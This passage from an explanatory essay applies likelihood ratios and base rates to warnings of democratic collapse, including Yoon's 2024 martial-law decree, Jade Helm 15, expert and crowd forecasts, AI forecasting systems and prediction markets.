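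Separating the steps shows which one an argument is about. Kim Boo-kyum, a former prime minister from Kim Min-seok's own party, thought martial law unlikely partly because the government would have to lift it as soon as the National Assembly asked. That was a good reason to expect martial law to fail, as it did, but a poor reason to think Yoon would not try it. The economist Tyler Cowen's argument that the American state is too large for anyone to capture likewise bears on cooperation and success, but hardly on intent.

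The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Leaders tend to attempt a takeover when they expect to get away with it, so the attempts that occur should succeed more often than a randomly chosen plot would. Under the invented numbers, one attempt in five succeeds (0.5 × 0.4), whereas Chin and Wright's rate for self-coups was above 0.8. Using 0.8 instead gives a total of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, four times the original answer. Canceling an election is not quite the same as a self-coup, but anyone who keeps the one-in-five rate needs a reason to think the country is different.

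An estimate based on a single chain of steps also tends to be too low, because it covers only one route. In the example, a leader who wants to end democracy has a 10 percent chance of doing it by canceling the election (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If two other routes, jailing the main opponents and refusing to accept defeat, are equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Multiplying by 0.6 for intent gives 16 percent. This assumes that the routes fail independently. If the same judges would block all three, the answer is closer to 6 percent. The estimate should also be slightly higher because some leaders end democracy without having intended to at the start. Since adding steps lowers an estimate and adding routes raises it, a forecaster who does only one of these can skew the result substantially.

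### What each piece of evidence is worth

The standard measure of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false

Suppose that 80 percent of leaders who plan martial law call their opponents traitors, and that 40 percent of leaders with no such plan do so too. The insult then has a likelihood ratio of 2. The forecaster converts the earlier probability to odds and multiplies by this ratio. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, which become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

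People who issue warnings often point out, perhaps correctly, that a would-be dictator would do exactly what the incumbent is doing, but they don't ask how many ordinary politicians would do it too. The South Korean warning is a good case to practice on because the evidence was public and nobody yet knew the outcome.

Yoon had called the opposition "anti-state forces." This was slight evidence of a plan, because calling rivals enemies of the state goes further than calling them incompetent, but politicians insult each other constantly and a president with no plan could easily have said it. Denials are almost no evidence, because an innocent nominee would give the same answer as a guilty one. Daum's *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024) reported that Kim Yong-hyun, Yoon's nominee for defense minister, told his confirmation hearing that he had "no intentions whatsoever"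 of proposing martial law. A court later convicted Kim of a central role in the insurrection.

The same court applied this kind of test to private remarks. According to the summary of its judgment in The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason"*, prosecutors cited remarks Yoon had made to Kim Yong-hyun over meals as signs of a long-standing plan. The judges answered that these could just as well have been complaints. They also thought the operation was too crude to have been planned far in advance.

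Past acts are usually better evidence than words. Few leaders who mean to respect elections have already tried to overturn one, so Trump's conduct in 2020 and Bolsonaro's in 2022 have a high likelihood ratio for intent. They are also evidence against cooperation, because both men failed. Yoon had no such record. Engel (2024), in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, recalls that soon after taking office he took nearly all of his party's lawmakers to a ceremony in Gwangju for the democracy movement that the army violently put down there in 1980. A president who meant to subvert democracy would be somewhat less likely to do that, so the ratio is slightly below 1. Warnings rarely include such evidence against intent.

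The Democratic Party's main evidence was Yoon's appointments. He had given several key military posts, including the command of military counterintelligence, to men from his old high school, and had now nominated another, Kim Yong-hyun, as defense minister. All leaders promote people they trust, so this deserves a modest ratio. Evidence that a leader had sought out people willing to obey an unlawful order would deserve a much higher one. The Miami Herald reported that a retired admiral told investigators Yoon had asked him in November 2023 whether he would do anything he was ordered to do. When he said he would follow orders that were just, Yoon allegedly became furious. A president without a plan would be very unlikely to have that conversation, but the public didn't know about it in 2024.

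Legal groundwork is stronger evidence of intent when the measure has few ordinary uses. Governments reorganize courts for many reasons, but they have fewer innocent reasons to seek a power to postpone elections in a loosely defined emergency. South Korea's Democratic Party cited documents from 2017, in which the military under an earlier conservative president had reviewed scenarios for martial law. An investigation under the next president, a Democrat, had found no illegal plot. Engel takes the documents more seriously and notes that they included ways to stop the National Assembly from reaching a quorum. Even on that reading, they came from a different government and would have existed whatever Yoon intended, so they were better evidence of how someone might carry out martial law than of whether Yoon would.

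Party lawmakers also cited unnamed sources. Candidates for the party's leadership had campaigned on impeaching Yoon, so they had a motive to repeat the rumor whether or not it was true. An anonymous report becomes valuable when it includes a detail that outsiders can check and would not have guessed, such as a date or the orders given to a particular unit. None of the September reports included such a detail.

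South Korea became a democracy in 1987 and had gone 37 years without martial law, so a forecaster might have started with about a 1 percent chance that it would be declared in the last four months of 2024. The ratios below are rough guesses for illustration.

| Evidence in September 2024 | How often would a president with no plan produce it? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The "anti-state forces" remark | Fairly often | 1.5 |
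| Yoon's early conduct, such as the Gwangju visit | A little more often than a president with a plan | 0.8 |
| Schoolmates in key military posts | Often | 2 |
| Documents from 2017 | Just as often | 1 |
| Unnamed sources | Almost as often | 1.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 2.9, which raises the probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent. The warning deserved some weight, though most people who heard it were right to expect nothing to happen. A forecaster who left out the Gwangju visit and gave each of the other four signs a ratio of 3 would have reached 45 percent. That forecaster would have seemed very perceptive in December, but the same method would produce many false alarms elsewhere.

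### Counting signs twice and failing to add them up

Multiplying ratios in this way is correct only if the signs are independent, and political signs seldom are. Suppose a president appoints three old schoolmates to military posts, and each appointment on its own has a ratio of 2. A president who simply likes to promote schoolmates would make all three appointments without any plan, so once the forecaster has counted the first, the others add little, and the combined ratio is well below 8. For each new sign, the forecaster has to ask how surprising it would be to someone who already knew about the earlier ones.

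People can also make the opposite mistake of judging each act alone, finding an innocent explanation for it and forgetting it before the next one. The Turkish cautioners who voted "Insufficient but Yes" in 2010 did this when they weighed the constitutional amendments apart from the government's earlier partisan appointments and polarizing statements. Somer and McCoy say the alarmists took those into account.

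Suppose there were four such signs, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 after allowing for overlap. Each would be weak evidence alone, but together they would have a ratio of about 5, enough to raise a probability of 20 percent to 56 percent. A voter who dismissed each sign individually would still estimate 20 percent.

Many informed people viewed the package favorably. It passed with 58 percent of the vote on a turnout of 77 percent, and Tezcur called the result "a small but positive step" towards democratization. MERIP (2010) noted that the European Union had supported the amendments throughout and that President Barack Obama had phoned Erdoğan to congratulate him. These endorsements were not independent evidence of the Turkish government's good faith, because foreign governments had seen the same text as everyone else and mostly knew less about the context.

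The opposition's main argument was that the package would let the government extend its influence over the judiciary, as Carnegie Endowment's *Europe Must React to Turkey's Vote* (2010) reported the day after the vote. The New York Review of Books' *Turkey Packs the Court* compared the vote with Franklin Roosevelt's fight with the Supreme Court in 1937 and argued that foreign optimism rested on a misunderstanding. The opposition's claim was specific enough for observers to check by watching who became a judge, and it held up. Other critics' warning of an Islamist takeover was much vaguer and relied on the governing party's religious background. That background may have been a reason to assign a takeover a higher probability at the start, but the amendments were not further evidence of it, so critics who cited it again as a reason to fear the package were counting it twice.

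A determined observer who looks for a pattern can fit almost any government act into it. A useful safeguard is to write down in advance what the government could do that would lower the estimate, because an estimate that nothing could lower no longer depends on evidence.

### When an autocrat looks like a reformer

A would-be autocrat can also choose which evidence to produce. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) presents a formal model of this problem. In it, a government carries out a reform that may later allow it to act against the rule of law. Citizens see the reform and must decide whether to replace the government without being sure of its intentions. The main result is that citizens' support for the incumbent can lead to democratic backsliding over time, even if they fundamentally oppose authoritarian rule. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model's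 predictions.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Citizens think there is a 20 percent chance that their new government is a would-be autocrat. An autocrat would certainly reform the courts, and an ordinary reformer would do so half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and after the reform citizens put the chance of an autocrat at one in three. Suppose that keeping an ordinary reformer in office is worth 1 to them, compared with the alternative, and that keeping an autocrat costs them 1.5. The expected value of keeping the government is

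(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.17

This is positive, so voters keep the incumbent. In one case out of three, the incumbent is an autocrat whom they would all have voted out had they known. By the time they find out, the autocrat may control the courts that could have helped them.

If only a quarter of ordinary reformers would change the courts, the same reform would have a ratio of 4. The chance of an autocrat would rise to one in two, the expected value would fall to −0.25, and citizens would replace the government. A would-be autocrat therefore does best with reforms that honest politicians also want, or with a package like Türkiye's in which most items are welcome. So an incumbent's popularity is poor evidence that their intentions are harmless or that voters have turned against democracy.

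In the model, the government has intentions that citizens can't see, but some leaders may not have settled intentions. The court that convicted Yoon thought that he had gradually become fixated on the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts, and had decided on December 1 to use force. If so, even someone who knew exactly what he was thinking in August would have found that he resented the opposition but had no plan to use force.

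Jelnov and Senkov's *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* studies a similar uncertainty when an incumbent responds to a crisis with restrictions. The opposition and the citizens want a policy that suits the situation, but an incumbent with dictatorial aims can begin authoritarian rule with restrictions that nobody protests. A real crisis lowers the likelihood ratio, because an honest leader might impose the same restrictions. This is why Poroshenko's 2018 martial law, which followed a Russian attack, was so hard to interpret. Yoon's decree followed no attack, and few people took it for an ordinary security measure. If the High Court is right about the drones, Yoon had hoped for a North Korean provocation that would have made the decree look much more like an ordinary security measure.

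### Two warnings of martial law

In the summer of 2015, the American military held an exercise called Jade Helm 15 in several states, including twelve counties in Texas. Some Texans feared it was cover for a federal takeover under Obama. The predictions included martial law, mass roundups and gun seizures, according to The Texas Tribune's *In Bastrop, Jade Helm Begins With a Whimper* (2015). In April about 200 people packed a meeting in Bastrop County to question an Army officer. The exercise began quietly in July and ended without a takeover.

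In both countries, opponents of the president interpreted military news as preparation for martial law, the government denied it, and commentators laughed. The likelihood ratios can help us judge which of the two warnings was more reasonable at the time, because they are based only on what people could have known then. The outcomes can't settle that question.

An ordinary exercise would have produced nearly everything the worried Texans noticed. CBS News' *"Jade Helm" is over, and Texas is still standing* described an Army map that labeled Texas and Utah "hostile", but war games need a designated enemy, and the Army said it had chosen the areas because the terrain resembled foreign combat zones. People also shared photographs of military convoys, which any large exercise would put on the roads. In The Texas Tribune's *Jade Helm 15* (2015), a county judge and retired Marine who had taken part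 in similar operations reassured residents.

The closure of several Walmart stores was stranger. They shut abruptly and at the same time, and the company blamed plumbing problems (Snopes, 2015). But a strange event supports a claim only if the event would be more likely if the claim were true, and someone planning to impose martial law would have no particular reason to close Walmart stores.

When the officer at the Bastrop meeting said that the exercise was not a preparation for martial law, a man in the audience replied, "That's what you say." Government Executive's *Is the Defense Department Actually Messing with Texas?* (2015) presents him as someone who would not be convinced. He was right that the denial proved nothing, but wrong to think that the other evidence proved anything. The next day Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the State Guard to monitor the exercise. To a worried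 Texan this must have looked like confirmation from someone with better information, but the Bastrop meeting itself seems to have persuaded Abbott to act, so his order added little new evidence. In 2018 Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, blamed much of the fear on Russian bots and the American far-right media, The Texas Tribune (2018) reported. If he was right, many of the apparently separate reports had the same few origins.

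The cases also differ on the four steps. A takeover of Texas would have needed large numbers of soldiers to detain fellow citizens during an exercise the Army had announced months earlier, without anyone revealing the plan. Yoon needed a decree the constitution allowed him to issue and a few commanders willing to act on it.

The obvious objection to the Korean warning was that the opposition held 170 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly and could vote to lift martial law. Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party's leader, answered this by suggesting that the government might arrest lawmakers to prevent the vote. The court later found that Kim Yong-hyun had read out a list of fourteen people to arrest, and that the arrest teams were to seize three of them first, including Lee and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party. Han had mocked the warning in September, saying he was "dying to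 know" of even a shred of evidence for it.

So an observer in 2024 had good reason to take the Korean warning more seriously than the Texan one, although neither event looked probable. The chance was perhaps 3 percent in Korea and practically zero in Texas. Engel admits that he was among the many who didn't see martial law coming, and thinks that people had good reason to dismiss Kim Min-seok's warning as partisan talk. He is partly right, because the lack of proof was a good reason to doubt that martial law was coming, but it didn't justify treating the possibility as a joke. A newspaper column in Daum's *The abysmal fall of a former democracy fighter* called Kim's accusations groundless, when "weak" would have been accurate.

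The warning also missed part of what happened. Yoon sent more troops to three offices of the National Election Commission than to the National Assembly, looking for proof of election fraud. He had never publicly endorsed the fraud theories, and they played no part in the Democratic Party's case in September. Cooperation also turned out to be a matter of degree. The soldiers went where their commanders sent them but held back from using the force needed to stop the vote, and Engel attributes the failure mostly to their restraint. Han Dong-hoon attacked the decree at once, according to Chung Min Lee's *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis* (2024).

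Kim Min-seok had softened his claim in September, saying that his evidence was circumstantial and that he mainly wanted to warn the government. In October he repeated the claim and accused Yoon of deliberately provoking a crisis with North Korea, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Min-seok* reported. That version came closer to what the High Court found in the drone case. On December 5, two days after Yoon declared martial law, Kim told a radio program that he was "100 percent certain" of a second declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024). Yoon never made one, and the National Assembly impeached him nine days after Kim's prediction.

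## How accurate the warnings have been

Kim Min-seok was right about martial law in 2024 but wrong about a second decree. Two forecasts are too few to judge how far to trust his next warning. A fair test needs many forecasts by the same sort of people, stated as probabilities and checked afterwards. American political scientists have such a record, and they expected about twice as much trouble as occurred.

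### Sixty-nine forecasts of trouble

*The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Little and Bright Line Watch, examines four surveys in which political scientists estimated the probability of 82 future events. The researchers classed 73 of these events as unambiguously bad for democracy, such as election disputes that lead to violence and kill more than ten people. The outcomes of 69 of the 73 were known by the time of the study. On average, 254 experts forecast each event.

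Experts gave the events an average probability of about 45 percent, but only 22 percent of them occurred. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, just before the presidential election, where the average was 44 percent and 11 percent of the events occurred.

The experts were well calibrated about events they thought very unlikely. Events to which an expert gave less than a 10 percent chance (5 percent on average) happened 3 percent of the time. But the experts greatly overestimated the chances of events they thought more likely. Events that an expert put at 40 to 50 percent happened less than a quarter of the time, and those put above 90 percent happened only 61 percent of the time. So when one political scientist calls a blow to democracy almost certain, the chance that it will happen, judging by this record, is about 60 percent.

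The group's forecasts were more accurate than those of its individual members. Little and Bright Line Watch took the median forecast (the middle one when ranked) for each of 69 events. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50 percent occurred, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent did. About 15 of the 69 events (22 percent) occurred overall, so only about one of the 13 with medians in between can have happened. In this record, an event with a median forecast of 60 percent has therefore been unlikely to occur.

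The only event that happened despite a low forecast was the indictment of Hunter Biden, the president's son, by the end of 2023. It is a strange item for a list of unambiguous harms, since many people would see the prosecution of a sitting president's son as a sign that prosecutors were independent.

### Which experts did best, and how to correct the rest

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, though they still overstated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Their mean squared error was below 0.2. Respondents from outside political science or from its smaller subfields had the highest error, only slightly below the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50 percent. The quarter of experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings did about as badly. Experts who completed ten or more of the surveys were more accurate than those who completed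 one or two.

The link between low ratings and bad forecasts gives some support to Little and Meng's suspicion that expert ratings of democracy are too gloomy. But the same study also supports their critics, because the people who know the country best and answer most often were the most accurate.

The researchers then tried to improve the forecasts in two ways. They used the median instead of individual answers, and they corrected for pessimism with a curve fitted to how often events at each forecast level had happened. This correction lowers a forecast of 50 percent to 14 percent and one of 70 percent to 41 percent, but leaves a forecast of 98 percent almost unchanged.

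| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, uncorrected | 0.20 |
| Median of all experts, uncorrected | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts, corrected | 0.10 |

Someone who knew only that 22 percent of the events would happen could answer 22 percent every time and score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. That is a harder benchmark than 0.25, and the uncorrected median of hundreds of experts did no better. The corrected median did clearly better, so the experts knew which bad events were more likely than others but misjudged how likely bad events were in general.

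The 0.10 probably makes the correction look slightly better than it is, because Little and Bright Line Watch seem to have scored it on the same events they used to fit it. They also point out that the 69 outcomes are not independent, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap is luck. In the 2024 election, for example, the experts had been confident that Trump would attack the late shift toward Democrats as officials counted mail ballots, but he was winning and had no reason to. A narrow Harris victory might have set off several of the feared events together, and the same forecasts would then have looked much more accurate.

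The surveys also included only nine neutral or positive events, such as whether Joe Biden would be the Democratic nominee in 2024, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. So the study can't distinguish pessimism about democracy from a general habit of overrating the chance of anything a survey mentions. If respondents have that habit, predictions that democracy will recover need the same discount as predictions that it will fail.

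### Nine forecasts for Trump's second term

In November 2024, Bright Line Watch surveyed 539 political scientists about the coming presidential term and published their median forecasts in *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024). Little's study lists nine of the forecasts that were still open. Two years later, the outcomes of most of the nine are fairly clear.

| Event | Median forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
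|---|---|---|
| Justice Department told to suspend a prosecution over the 2020 election or January 6 | 98% | Happened on Trump's first day |
| Trump pardons himself for federal charges | 79% | Has not happened; he had no charges left to pardon |
| Justice Department told to investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | Happened, on an ordinary reading |
| New board to review generals and recommend removals | 70% | No sign of one |
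| Administration deports millions of undocumented immigrants | 67% | Depends on who counts as deported |
| Trump's appointees use the communications regulator to challenge a broadcast license | 65% | Arguably happened |
| Administration fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | Happened in 2025 |
| Senate parliamentarian removed by June 30, 2025 | 50% | Did not happen |
| Trump attempts to stay in power past January 2029 | 45% | Open |

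A forecast can fail for reasons that have little to do with a leader's restraint. Some predicted that Trump would pardon himself, but special counsel Jack Smith dropped both federal cases against him before he took office, which removed the occasion for a pardon.

Whether other items came true depends on how they were worded. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) records that Trump told Attorney General Pam Bondi in a social media post to prosecute his political enemies. The Justice Department later sent subpoenas to five Minnesota Democrats, including Governor Tim Walz, the party's 2024 candidate for vice president. Most people would call that investigating a leading Democrat. The administration's deportation figures for its first year reached the millions only by including people who it said had left on their own.

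The broadcasting forecast is harder to judge. In September 2025, Brendan Carr, whom Trump appointed to chair the Federal Communications Commission, pressured ABC over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and the network temporarily suspended Kimmel's show. Whether such pressure counts as a challenge to a license depends on how the term is defined.

Three of the first eight events have clearly happened, or five if the deportations and the broadcast license both count. That is 38 to 63 percent, compared with an average forecast of 71 percent. The experts were too pessimistic again, but eight events, two of them doubtful, are too few to show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since the earlier surveys. The correction for pessimism has a mixed record. It improved the forecast for the parliamentarian, cutting it from 50 to 14 percent, and so far it has improved the one for the board of generals. But it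 would also have cut the forecasts for the broadcast license and the civil service firings to about 30 percent, and tens of thousands of people did lose their jobs. Bright Line Watch based the size of the correction on the years before 2025, so it may be too strong for a president who does more of what experts fear.

The most serious of the nine events is still unresolved. Trump has acknowledged that he is not eligible to run for a third term. This lowers the estimated probability a little, but a leader who planned to stay in office might well say the same thing three years ahead. In the earlier surveys, one in 40 events with a median estimate below 50 percent happened.

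### The Threat Index

Surveys like these are months apart, and participants gain nothing by being right. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), a forecasting tournament built with Bright Line Watch and opened in December 2025, tries to improve on both points. Anyone can enter, change their forecasts as news arrives and compete for a share of $10,000. The tournament has 39 questions for each two-year period, covering elections, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks on power and public information. Each question is about an observable event, such as federal prosecutors charging a journalist under the Espionage Act. Metaculus resolves a question as Yes once a qualifying event occurs, and normally resolves it as No only when the period ends. The index's value is the average probability across all the questions.

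According to Bright Line Watch, 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025–2026 had occurred by August 2026. Trump had pardoned at least ten of his associates, and the White House had directed agencies to target prominent critics. The government had opened investigations of at least five leading universities and tried to strip a naturalized American of citizenship for conduct after naturalization. Senior Justice Department officials had overridden normal procedures to pursue an opponent of the president and to protect an ally. A court had held part of the executive branch in contempt, and Congress had passed new limits on voting or registration. Murders or attempted murders of judges and legislators also counted, although private individuals were responsible.

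Four of the 11 questions had resolved before the index opened, so they were not real forecasts. Of the seven that resolved later, five were the ones forecasters considered most likely. They considered the other two unlikely. They gave a 13 percent chance that a cabinet agency would award a firm $100 million or more after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security gave such a contract to GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a super PAC (a political fund with no limit on donations) that supports Trump. Forecasters also gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post within months of serving. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress in January 2026.

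Both events had already happened while the forecasts were still low. The forecasters missed something in the public record, so better judgment about the future would not have helped them.

A Yes on this index also falls far short of a democratic breakdown, because most of the questions are about attempts. Bright Line Watch therefore asked its experts in July 2026 how far an attempt would get if one were made. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile Democrat in 2027 or 2028, they put the chance of charges at 79 percent but the chance of a conviction by 2030 at 7 percent. If a losing candidate for governor or senator refused to concede, they gave a 27 percent chance that, by the end of January 2027, either that candidate would have been sworn in or nobody would. Bright Line Watch thinks 27 percent is probably too high, though it has no earlier forecasts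 of this type to check against.

### Experts, crowds and AI forecasters

Several companies now enter AI systems in forecasting tournaments against people, and the best finish near the top. Mantic's system came eighth of more than 550 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2025. Preseen's came third of more than 1,200 in the spring of 2026. As of August 2026, FutureSearch's was sixth of more than 500 in a tournament still under way.

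Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports probabilities from experts, Metaculus forecasters and Mantic's system for the same ten dangers. After the correction for pessimism, the typical gap between experts and Metaculus forecasters was only 9 percentage points, and the Metaculus forecasters were more pessimistic on six of the ten. Mantic's forecasts were often much lower. Experts gave a 53 percent chance that the government would try to revoke someone's citizenship for conduct after naturalization, compared with 60 percent from Metaculus forecasters and 18 percent from Mantic, and the government did try. Mantic's written reasons relied heavily on how often such things had happened before, which in the United States was hardly ever. Using base rates from quieter years commonly carries the risk of underestimating such dangers. But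 Mantic's caution sometimes helped. It gave a 7 percent chance that an American citizen would be transferred to a prison abroad by the end of 2026, compared with 41 percent from the experts, and no such case had met the criteria by August.

Preseen and FutureSearch joined the comparison in 2026. Their systems found the Lacore and GEO Group cases, and Metaculus then resolved both questions as Yes. Their research into corporate mergers also led Metaculus to annul a question that misdescribed what the regulators do. On four other questions, one or both systems gave a high probability based on events that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria.

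| Question for 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Resolved Yes by August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| $100 million award after a $1 million payment | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | No |
| Justice Department announces a case against a high-profile opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | No |
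| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | No |
| Official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | No |

A person who checks 39 questions now and then will miss a filing by a candidate in one congressional district, while an AI system can search for it every time. Such thorough searches find many events that nearly qualify, and Preseen and FutureSearch counted them too readily. The answer in the fourth row also depends on the definition of "high-profile", which covers only current and former presidents and vice presidents, top congressional leaders and people who managed an impeachment of the sitting president. Subpoenas to a governor therefore don't count.

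Most of the disagreement between human and AI forecasts was about the past. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026 (1 would be perfect agreement), but 0.88 for 2027–2028, which had not yet begun. The AI systems' average forecasts for 2027–2028 also differed, at 42 percent for FutureSearch, 34 percent for Mantic and 31 percent for Preseen.

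Human and machine forecasters have also underestimated how highly experts would rate American democracy. Metaculus forecasters predicted that Bright Line Watch's experts would rate it at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025, and Mantic's system predicted 52. The experts' rating in late December was 60. It fell to 56 after American forces seized Venezuela's president on January 3, still above both forecasts.

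### Questions about the midterms

Before the November 2026 elections, forecasters on Metaculus mostly expected the voting to go ahead normally. In June they gave an 85 percent chance that the midterms would count as "free and fair," and a 9 percent chance that a court would block an election result because of fraud in 2025 or 2026. On the site's *2026 US Midterm Elections* page, they gave Democrats a 95.8 percent chance of winning the House, so hardly any can have expected the incumbent to prevent an opposition victory.

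The forecasters were less sure that losing candidates would concede. One index question is whether two or more losing major-party candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to do so. Metaculus forecasters put the probability at about 17 percent over the summer, and the experts' corrected forecast was 14 percent. The three AI systems' estimates ranged from 26 to 42 percent.

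The first reports after the election differed on whether losers were accepting defeat. On November 4, Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted Wired's finding that people who had predicted a rigged vote appeared to be accepting heavy defeats. Eight days later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that refusals to concede seemed more frequent than ever.

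Individual cases show why the exact criteria matter. Everett (2026), in *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*, reported that Jones, the Democrat in Alabama's governor's race, would not concede on election night, but a candidate who waits for more votes is not necessarily refusing to accept the result. In Alaska, the Republican senator Dan Sullivan held out for a week after the Associated Press called his race for Mary Peltola. He then accepted the certified result while pointing to investigations that were still open, according to Hanson (2026), in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*. This still counts as a concession, though a late and grudging one. The index period runs until December 31, so questions like this one can't normally resolve as No before then.

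Forecasters have been too optimistic before about whether a losing candidate would concede. In October 2020, the Metaculus community gave a 63 percent chance that either Biden or Trump would concede by November 17 (*Will either Joe Biden or Donald Trump concede*, 2020). Trump had lost by that date but had not conceded. Lowering every alarming forecast as a correction would have made that error worse.

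### Who chooses the questions

The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes often about forecasting, likes the Threat Index but doubts whether its list of questions is neutral. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, he gives the example of a question about payments to groups linked to the president, which also covers purchases of a cryptocurrency linked to the president. Such coins have so far been a Republican form of corruption, so leaving them out would have tilted the question against Democrats. But nobody can show that Bright Line Watch searched equally hard for the forms that Democrats prefer.

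A reader of the Metaculus announcement went further and called the list things that left-wing academics expected Trump to do. The reader also objected to the scoring of earlier years, in which the Biden administration got a No on whether Justice Department leaders had bent the rules to protect the president's family, even though the department had offered Hunter Biden a plea deal. Metaculus answered that outlets across the political spectrum cite Bright Line Watch and that the group's reports have also criticized the left, but it agreed to reconsider calling the group "nonpartisan."

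Alexander's most damaging point is that the index could show a rising threat between 2021 and 2025 even if democracy had not weakened. Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025, and Metaculus then worked out which of the events had occurred in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. People writing such a list in 2025 naturally think of what worries them at the time, and they may find it dull to ask about things that have already happened.

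This objection applies much less to the forecasts themselves. A one-sided list changes how many of the events come true, but a forecaster who sees the list can still give each event the right probability. Likewise, the 22 percent in Little's study depends on which events the researchers chose, but the gap between 22 and 45 percent is the experts' own error.

Alexander trusts the comparison between the forecasts for 2025–2026 and those for 2027–2028, because forecasters answered the same questions about both periods when the index opened. They expected the threat to be no worse in the later period. The index value for 2027–2028 was 47 percent in late 2025 and had fallen to 39 percent when he wrote. He suggests that the fall may be due to the smooth elections of November 2025 and a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general and an opponent of Trump. He also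 expects the index to become more useful over time, because nobody in 2025 could have tailored the questions to the controversies of 2035.

Alexander also worries that partisans could flood Metaculus with extreme answers. The site uses the median forecast, which a few extreme answers can't move far, but many of the questions have only about 90 forecasters, so a hundred determined newcomers could outvote them. He would like some of the questions copied to sites where people bet real money, because other bettors could profit by correcting a distorted price.

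### Betting on the end of American democracy

The Threat Index has no question on whether American democracy will end, but other forecasting sites do. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), an October post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected their forecasts. The forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, and a 3 percent chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Polymarket bettors, who trade with real money, gave Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2028 election. Manifold users, who trade with play money, put the chance of "the end of Democracy as we know it" at 48 percent, and the chance that the country would still be a liberal democracy, by V-Dem's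 classification, when Trump's term ended at 61 percent.

The forecasts aren't very consistent. In one market, Manifold users gave a 15 percent chance that Trump would seriously attempt a third term, but in another they gave a 25 percent chance that he would attempt to run for a third term. They put the chance of a civil war before 2030 at 13 percent, while Metaculus forecasters put the chance of one before 2031 at 4 percent, even though their question covered an extra year.

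The warnings are hard to score partly because it is unclear what counts as democratic collapse. The rules of Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* list a run for a third term, martial law at any point and a refusal to hand over power as examples of what might qualify. They also require a "fundamental ending" of democracy that several major news organizations declare. Someone who bought Yes in May 2026, when the price was 42 percent, could have been betting on a brief local declaration of martial law, a coup or the opinions of editors. A question that relies on V-Dem's classification has a published answer, but that answer is subject to the dispute over V-Dem's experts. V-Dem moved the United States out of the liberal class in its next report, a change that few people would call the end of democracy as they knew it.

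The 2023 forum essay predicted fascist dictatorships across most of the West. Manifold has a better-defined market on this prediction, with stated criteria, titled *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic by 2034?* In October 2025, its traders gave the prediction a 6 percent chance.

Long delays also distort prices. Suppose an event four years away has a 1 percent chance of happening, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 5 cents. A trader who knows this can bet against it for 95 cents and almost certainly receive $1 in four years, a return of about 1.3 percent a year. A savings account paying 4 percent would turn the 95 cents into $1.11, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. At that interest rate, betting against the event becomes worthwhile only when the contract costs more than about 15 cents. Prices for unlikely, distant events can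 therefore stay several times too high.

Interest can't be the whole explanation. In late November 2020, after the election, traders still paid up to 9 cents on the dollar for a Trump victory by more than 280 electoral votes, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*. Trump could not have won by that margin even if all his lawsuits had succeeded. The argument about interest also doesn't apply to the 25 percent figure, because Metaculus forecasters don't put up any money. Polymarket now pays about 4 percent interest on some long-term bets, which removes most of the distortion there.

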